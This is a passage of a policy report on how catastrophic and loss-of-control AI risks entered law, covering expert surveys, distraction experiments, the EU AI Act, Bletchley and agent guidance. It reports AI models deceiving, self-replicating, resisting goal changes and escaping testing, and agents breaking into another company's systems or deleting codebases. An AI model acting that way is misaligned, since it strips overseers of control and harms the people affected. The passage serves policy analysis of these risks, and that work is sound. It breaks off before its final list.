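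The most useful questions for judging the committees are about Stuart Russell's argument, quoted in the survey, that a very capable system may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Seventy percent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, while 11 percent said it was not a real one. But 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks.

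A committee that followed this survey would have mentioned the control problem, recommended research on it and ranked it below the problems of existing systems. The White House report and the Beijing principles did roughly that. The AI HLEG's short paragraph comes close, but its footnote says that many people find such ideas unrealistic and omits how many researchers took them seriously. The frameworks that did not mention the problem gave it less weight than experts did.

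Those committees could have known about the survey. It was the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017, according to an AI Impacts *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who led the survey. An earlier poll would have been a weaker guide. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) noted that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. Walsh asked a broader group of AI experts, whose median answer was 2061.

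### How the forecasts moved

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the rounds. A separate survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used similar questions in late 2019, as the first wave of frameworks was ending.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task better | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share giving that outcome at least 10% |
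|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | No figure |
| Late 2019 | 2060 (every or almost every task) | No figure | No figure |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 38% |

Expert opinion therefore hardly changed while the committees were at work. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of disaster was the same in 2023, when AI scientists and company heads publicly warned of extinction, as in 2016. Growing pessimism among researchers can't explain why the subject became prominent in 2023, but the change in the forecast date might, because it moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

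The exact numbers are not very reliable. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave dates about 70 years later when asked about automating every occupation than when asked about automating every task, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. A related study found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

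The 5 percent median probably isn't the result of people already worried about AI filling in the survey more often. AI Impacts reports the same median among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. But a self-selected group can give a very different answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the average answer to a similar question was about 50 percent among people at a Harvard talk, before the talk began.

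Grace ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by late October 2025, so the evidence on more recent opinion is patchier. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, volunteers who had made predictions about 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. These volunteers were hardly typical, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes what seems to be the same group as, roughly, junior AI professionals who think such systems might have horrible consequences. It gives their expected date as 2040.

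Specialists have also disagreed widely about particular milestones. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at 30 percent.

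Opinion about the pace of AI development also seems to have shifted. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. In a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

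### Do stories about extinction reduce concern about present harm?

Experiments on crowding out have mostly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, which is the opposite of what happened in the first-wave frameworks. The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

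Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

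The table shows how much headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance, after allowing for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
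| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only one of the last three rows contains a negative number, though all three should if stories about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms. That drop, of 0.42 points, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The third study partly replicated the other two, but the same researchers ran it with participants from the same online service.

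This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. The study also put no limit on total concern, since participants could give every harm the top score. Hoes was suitably careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

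The more relevant question for the first-wave frameworks is whether reading about discrimination makes people less worried about losing control of AI. Responses from the group that read about immediate risks could help answer this, but the article analyses only the distraction claim.

Other evidence suggests that extinction would attract less public concern than more familiar risks if the two did compete. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. They argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth and find it hard to picture themselves in the story. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and wanted to find effective messages, so they had no obvious reason to play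 down the appeal of messages about extinction. Hilgartner and Bosk thought drama would help a problem gain attention, but it may help less when the danger is hard to imagine.

### The case that extinction is a distraction

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make the best case for the distraction claim. They wrote it for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which says that it takes long-term risks seriously. Their argument is about how institutions set priorities, so it doesn't depend on the public's mood:

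1. Longtermists measure a risk by multiplying its probability by the number of people it affects, including everyone who might ever live.
2. That number is so large that even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm limited to the present.
3. Someone who reasons this way will put extinction first however bad the present harms are, so the two concerns can't be treated as equals.
4. Wealthy foundations and technology companies support this way of thinking, which gives it influence over research and law.

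Loi and colleagues write that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They add that the focus on extinction suits companies, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't, whereas rules against discrimination cost money now.

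Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) argue in *Talking existential risk into being* that describing AGI as inevitable affects which technologies people fund and regulate, and so draws money and attention away from the problems of existing AI.

The argument about multiplication is strong against anyone who ranks risks purely by expected value over all future generations. Many people who worry about extinction don't rank risks this way, and they don't need to. If AI had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction within a century, the median answer to one version of the 2023 question, it would be among the worst dangers facing people already alive.

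Loi and colleagues object that such percentages are personal opinions, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by tossing the coin repeatedly. They are right that a survey can't turn guesses into measurements. But a committee that leaves out the risk is guessing too, because it assumes the chance is small enough to ignore.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, respond to the distraction claim by checking whether talk of extinction has had the effects critics describe. Critics say that it increases investment in AI, but the paper argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also say that it leads politicians to neglect present harms. In 2024, however, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Public interest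 in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and AI ethics organisations had kept their funding.

The paper is not a neutral assessment, because one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. It does acknowledge that there can be trade-offs. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data may do little to reduce existential risk, so money spent on one aim may not help the other. The evidence on search interest and funding also doesn't rule out that AI ethics would have grown even faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

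The two kinds of risk may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a larger threat. If so, work on present harms also partly addresses catastrophic risk, and a committee has less reason to treat the two as competing. Reducing present harms helps less with the control problem, because even a healthy democracy would need engineers who know how to build a system that accepts correction.

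### Counting newspaper articles

Counts of news coverage can show whether one subject gained attention while another lost it. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied AI coverage in 30 years of *New York Times* articles. They found that it had increased sharply since 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. In the most recent years, however, worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI had all become more common.

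Newspapers were covering AI more, so several concerns could get more attention at once, and they don't seem to have crowded each other out. A drafter who read the *New York Times* in 2016 would probably have come across the fear of losing control of AI, so first-wave committees are less likely to have omitted it out of ignorance. But much of this coverage could have been about film robots and famous people's warnings, and a committee that wanted to look serious may have had good reason to avoid both.

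The study ends in 2016, before most of the frameworks were published. A study of later coverage would need to distinguish the number of articles on a subject from the subject's share of all AI coverage, because one can rise while the other falls. If a newspaper runs 40 articles on biased algorithms out of 100 on AI in one year, and 90 out of 300 in the next, the number more than doubles but the share falls from 40 to 30 percent. Someone could cite the falling share as evidence of crowding out, or the rising number as evidence against it.

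### From private opinions to a committee's agenda

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It leaves open whether institutions behave differently, for example when they set agendas, distribute money or choose experts.

There are good reasons to think that committees handle competing concerns differently from participants in surveys and experiments. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about ten things at once, but a committee with ten hours of meetings can't discuss ten subjects for two hours each. Two people who reject a question's premise barely affect a survey's average, but they can keep a passage out of a document that requires consensus. Participants in an online experiment read the headlines a researcher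 provides, while committee members choose what to read and usually arrive with firm opinions.

Crowding out could therefore occur in a committee even if every member passed Hoes and Gilardi's test. It might also not occur, because talking in a group sometimes widens the range of subjects, as *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) found. Participants who only listed the harms of medical AI mostly named damage to health, loss of a service and loss of privacy, which made up 79 percent of their answers. Participants who read a speculative story named a wider range, and those who also discussed the story named the widest, including political harms and violence that the others missed.

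Those participants did not have to agree on anything or fit their answers onto a page. In a closer test, researchers would ask small groups to draft principles for AI by a deadline. Half of the groups would first read about a biased computer program used in courts. The researchers would time how long each group spent on the control problem and check whether it reached the final draft. No such experiment is known.

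## How catastrophic risk entered law and policy

Between 2020 and 2026, governments turned the first-wave principles into law and began to legislate on catastrophic risk, but mostly did the two separately. The AI HLEG's requirements became the EU's rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Catastrophic risk entered policy later, through a British strategy paper, two public statements and an international summit.

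### What the EU took from its ethics guidelines

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a discussion paper ahead of legislation. It listed the AI HLEG's seven requirements and proposed turning much of their content into law for "high-risk" uses. Companies would have to meet standards for training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, with extra rules for identifying people remotely, such as by recognising faces in a crowd. None of the proposed rules corresponds to the AI HLEG's paragraph on longer-term concerns.

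Officials saw the main risks as threats to fundamental rights, safety and legal liability. They wanted to limit changes in the law to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". Nobody had a solution to the control problem, so it would not have qualified. They also wrote that humans "determine and programme the goals" of an AI system. That is reassuring only if people can state their goals precisely, and Russell and colleagues and the IEEE's committee on AGI had both doubted that they can.

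The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the first version of the EU AI Act, in April 2021. Officials described its requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG". Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, so a program for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, while similar software for sorting a company's post would not.

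This works for products with one job, but a general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters, so it has no single purpose to look up. Boine and Rolnick, in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), compared regulating such models under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The list was also limited to uses whose risks had "already materialised" or were likely to do so in the near future. Officials could add to it later, but only within areas the Act had already defined.

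According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), general-purpose models were "virtually unknown" when the Commission wrote its proposal, and "fully absent" from it. "Virtually unknown" is a little generous to the Commission, since OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in mid-2020, and specialists were already discussing it. But few businesses were using such models, and drafters would have found nothing about them in the AI HLEG's work.

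### A British paragraph from 2021

The British government was the first of these authorities to put AGI into a national policy. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" here means pursuing goals other than those people intended.

Unlike the AI HLEG, the British government named a body, its Office for AI, to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks. This work would include evaluating the government's own technical expertise. Ministers also promised to monitor progress in AI more closely, as American officials had planned to do in 2016. The section setting out these plans also covers deepfakes and attacks on critical infrastructure. In it, the government asks officials to work with the national security agencies on AI as "a top-level security issue".

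This passage appeared 14 months before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain it. Organised advocacy is a more likely explanation, though the evidence is thin. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a paper on an effective altruism forum, proposes measures that governments could adopt immediately to guard against misuse of very powerful AI or loss of control over a superintelligence. Advocates were therefore preparing specific requests for officials, which few had done when the first-wave committees were meeting. Nobody has shown that the strategy's drafters used this paper, and the passage led to no new law.

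### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, published another. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn.

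No laboratory announced a pause. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored people AI companies were already harming.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second statement on 30 May. It is one sentence long and puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many of the same people had signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction.

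The AI HLEG had reached agreement by playing down its examples of long-term risk. The Center for AI Safety instead named extinction in its statement but proposed no specific measures to prevent it, so people who disagreed about pauses, licences and open research could all sign.

On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also met the chief executives of the same three companies, and they mentioned "existential threats" in a joint statement afterwards. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

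### Washington and Bletchley

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Most of the order covered issues such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, but one section required companies to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to share their safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

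The order defined the models it covered by three dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The third danger put part of the control problem into a legal definition, seven years after the White House had set superintelligence aside. Until officials wrote a better definition, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations), or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

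Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue. The first-wave committees had tried hard to keep such stories out of their work.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park on the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They began with human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, and called them all critically important. They then warned that "frontier" models, the most capable ones, could be deliberately misused or raise "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

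The 28 governments reached agreement where the AI HLEG's 52 members could not, but they were agreeing on something different. Their declaration does not mention AGI, conscious machines or extinction. It ties the danger to models much like those already on sale and gives an ordinary reason for concern: people do not fully understand what the models can do. A delegate who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could accept all of this. The declaration also committed nobody to a particular rule.

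Company executives also attended, and the UK government scheduled talks between them, academics and civil society groups on how to make frontier AI safer. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models, which meant permanent public staff would work on AI safety. Later summits gave the subject less prominence, and the organisers dropped "safety" from the title, calling the 2025 Paris meeting an "AI Action Summit" and the 2026 Delhi meeting an "AI Impact Summit".

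### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's member states had begun to discuss general-purpose models before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed a clause that would have largely exempted such models. France proposed obligations for them the following spring, and by then the Future of Life Institute had also asked the EU to cover them. But when ChatGPT was released, nobody had yet proposed a special category for the most dangerous of these models.

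In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Late in the negotiations over the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy tried to prevent any regulation of the underlying models, taking up industry's argument that it would hold back innovation, according to Verfassungsblog. In December negotiators compromised on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk".

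Under the definition that accompanies *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that other companies build on the model. Providers have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

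The definition is wider than catastrophic risk in that it could cover large-scale discrimination, even if nobody died. But it excludes a specialised program that designs viruses, because such a program is not a general-purpose model. The governments at Bletchley had included such narrow systems, and Biden's lower threshold for biological data was meant to catch them. Scholars also use the term "systemic risk" differently. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* applies it to the concentration of power in a few rich companies.

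Under the Act, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Verfassungsblog objected that this measures a technical input rather than the effect on society, and that only a handful of models would qualify at first. The threshold also catches less as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that took slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026, and would escape the presumption without being any less dangerous. The Commission can change the threshold or classify a particular model itself, but only if it notices the need.

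The clearest evidence of how catastrophic risk entered the EU AI Act is in Recital 110, one of the passages that explain the law's purpose. Lawmakers credited "international approaches" with identifying risks from misuse and problems of control, in a phrase copied word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. They also listed weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves, followed by bias and disinformation.

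The final Act also draws on the older tradition. *Recital 27* cites the AI HLEG's guidelines and its seven principles. But the Act's text on loss of control came from the summit rather than from the Commission's own ethics experts.

### The OECD revises its principles

By contrast, the OECD's member governments revised their own first-wave text, changing the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles themselves in May 2024.

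| | 2019 | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| A system's objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Safety | Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk | The same, plus safeguards to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
| Misinformation | Not mentioned | Included among the values to protect |
| AGI or catastrophe | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

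The OECD said it reviewed its principles because of the rise of general-purpose AI models. Digital Policy Alert compared the two versions and counted three new provisions, including one on misinformation.

The change to the definition matters for the control problem. The 2019 wording described a system's objectives as set by people. The newer wording also allows for objectives that nobody wrote down, such as ones a system picked up from its training data. The new safeguard, as the OECD summarises it, covers "undesired behaviour" as well as harm, so it can apply before serious harm occurs. It does not address the harder question in the IEEE's chapter of how to build a system that has no reason to resist control.

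### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act describes only briefly what companies must do about systemic risk. Independent experts took comments from about a thousand participants and filled in the details in a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

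The chapter on safety and security requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down, and the chapter lists deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes as possible causes. The IEEE's chapter on AGI had included most of this nine years earlier.

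Early drafts of the code had also put large-scale discrimination on the main list. In March 2025 the drafters moved it to a second list of risks that companies need only consider, and civil society groups objected. The AI HLEG had made the opposite change. This is one of the few documented cases in which drafters demoted a near-term harm while giving catastrophic risk a place in the text. But other EU laws, including the AI Act's own high-risk rules, already covered discrimination, and the drafters could reasonably have thought it should be dealt with there.

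The code is also much more specific than the first-wave texts about who should manage risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the relevant commitment, which requires a company to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This follows practice in other safety-critical industries.

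### California and New York

American states moved next. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risk that the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm had co-sponsored. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

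SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The casualty threshold is far below human extinction. This makes the law easier to apply, because a court can count casualties, and avoids the argument about superintelligence.

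New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The New York law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic gave that bill lukewarm support after it was amended, and endorsed SB 53 outright.

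### From texts to enforcement

The EU's rules on systemic risk applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In announcing these powers, the Commission listed loss of control among the risks of large-scale harm that companies must address.

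Meanwhile, legislators delayed the part of the Act that came from the ethics guidelines. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), most duties for high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards were not ready. Companies that train frontier models must already assess whether people could lose control of them, but companies that sell hiring programs have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements on biased data.

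Enforcement is still at an early stage. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

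The Act may not cover such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that there was doubt about models that escape during testing. This is probably because the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a model under test may not be on the market yet.

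In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. The administration now has more say over releases than it would have had under Biden's order, which included a duty to notify the government. Outsiders can't judge how well the system works because, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials have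 refused to release information about it.

Three international initiatives followed in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

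| Text | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK National AI Strategy, 2021 | Policy paper | Newer plans have overtaken it |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Binding | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Non-binding | New Zealand joined in 2024 |
| AI Act's rules on systemic risk, 2024 | Binding | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| OECD Principles, revised 2024 | Non-binding | The 2024 version applies |
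| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary | In use as a way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Binding | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US pre-release access framework, 2026 | Voluntary on paper | In use, with little public information |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Non-binding | Signed by six countries and ten companies |
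| UN framework | Proposal | Guterres wants it by late 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

### The return of red lines

In 2021 the Commission revived some of the prohibitions that the AI HLEG had dropped, proposing to ban social scoring by public authorities and most live face recognition by police in public places. Legislators kept versions of both. These bans concern near-term harm, as do the bans they added in 2026 on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

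Campaigners now want similar limits for catastrophic risk. In September 2025, around the time of the UN General Assembly, The Future Society, a non-profit, and its partners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, they had not reached one.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a meeting in London that December, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what such limits might be. To guard against loss of control, participants suggested banning systems that change their own internal settings while in use, banning hidden communication between models, and denying advanced models access to large sums of money and to the computers that run them. These ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

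Participants also gave good reasons why such limits would be hard to enforce. Developers already use AI to improve AI, so any cut-off for self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. A model might behave well in tests but differently elsewhere. Governments might claim exemptions for national security, and a universal limit would need the United States and China to agree.

Most of the AI HLEG's red lines, such as citizen scoring, applied to what people do with AI. An inspector can check a city's records to find out whether it scores its residents. Several of the newer proposals apply to what a model does by itself, so an inspector would have to predict how it would behave in situations nobody has tried. Partly for this reason, participants recommended starting with the limits companies have already set for themselves and having regulators check whether they keep to them.

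### Why these risks got in when they did

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 best explains why the policy changes came in 2023. These systems weakened the White House's 2016 case for setting AGI aside, and officials could try them for themselves. But the releases do not explain the British paragraph of 2021 or the EU's early talks about general-purpose models, which came before them.

Advocates had been making their case since before the first-wave frameworks, mostly without success, so advocacy alone can't explain the change either. It probably determined which ideas officials turned to once they wanted to act. By 2023 the advocates had institutes, draft policies and well-known supporters, and von der Leyen could quote a sentence they had written.

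Company interest explains the statements about extinction risk better than it explains the laws. Company heads helped bring the risk to the attention of prime ministers, and warning that their products might be immensely powerful did them little commercial harm. Several of the same companies then fought binding rules in California, and industry objections nearly kept the underlying models out of the AI Act. This pattern is consistent with firms welcoming discussion of the risk more than regulation.

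Security agencies played a larger role than is often recognized. Officials had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks for decades, and had laws, budgets and staff for dealing with them. Biden's order and the EU code, among other documents, list loss of control beside those two dangers. Concern about loss of control had little support outside the committees in 2018, but by 2023 it could draw on the existing support for work against weapons and hacking. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American government used export controls to hold back Anthropic's models.

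The early ethics committees, as institutions, did very little to bring catastrophic risk into law and policy. The OECD is the main exception, and its change was modest. Some individuals, however, took part in both the early frameworks and the later work. Bengio helped with the Montréal Declaration, signed both 2023 statements and chaired a group that drafted the EU code. Tallinn, whose side had lost the AI HLEG's argument over a passage on AGI, joined the UN's advisory body on AI in 2023. So did Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly threatened to leave the AI HLEG over that passage.

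## How AI agents entered law and policy

By the end of 2025, an American executive order, a California law and a European code of practice had all dealt with models that escape human control. All three concern the most capable models and very large harms. Officials had written much less about ordinary AI agents, such as those that answer a company's email or order its supplies, though these agents can pay the wrong supplier or delete a customer's records. Several governments took up these smaller risks in 2026, when many companies were already using agents.

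### Guidance for products already in use

In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published non-binding guidance for companies that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it was the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind.

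The harms IMDA lists are mistakes, actions beyond an agent's authority, unfair treatment, data breaches and disruption to other systems. Its examples include a medical appointment booked for the wrong date and a deleted codebase. IMDA took part of its description of agents from the International AI Safety Report, a review for governments that Yoshua Bengio chairs and that also covers catastrophic risks. But IMDA itself focuses on current risks in workplaces such as offices, factories and hospitals.

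IMDA wanted to give companies more confidence to adopt agents. NIST, the US standards agency, gave a similar reason in February in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It noted that agents could already work for hours, manage email and shop, but feared "stunted adoption" if people could not rely on them or if different companies' agents could not work together. It planned to support standards written by industry, shared technical protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

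In May 2026 IMDA published a case study on the safe use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that automates everyday tasks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority published case study on safe deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). Six days later it updated the framework. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the new version drew on companies' feedback and real cases, and covered systems with several agents and agents from outside suppliers.

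These officials did not have to settle whether future machines were realistic enough to mention, the question that had divided the AI HLEG, because companies were already buying agents. Sellers and buyers wanted to know how to use them safely. Digital ministries and standards agencies also routinely handle unreliable software, so agents fell within their existing work.

### Why agents strain rules written for single decisions

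Suppose an office manager tells an agent to replace a broken coffee machine for less than €300, and gives it access to the office's email and payment card. Rules written with a loan-scoring program in mind fit this agent badly, for four reasons:

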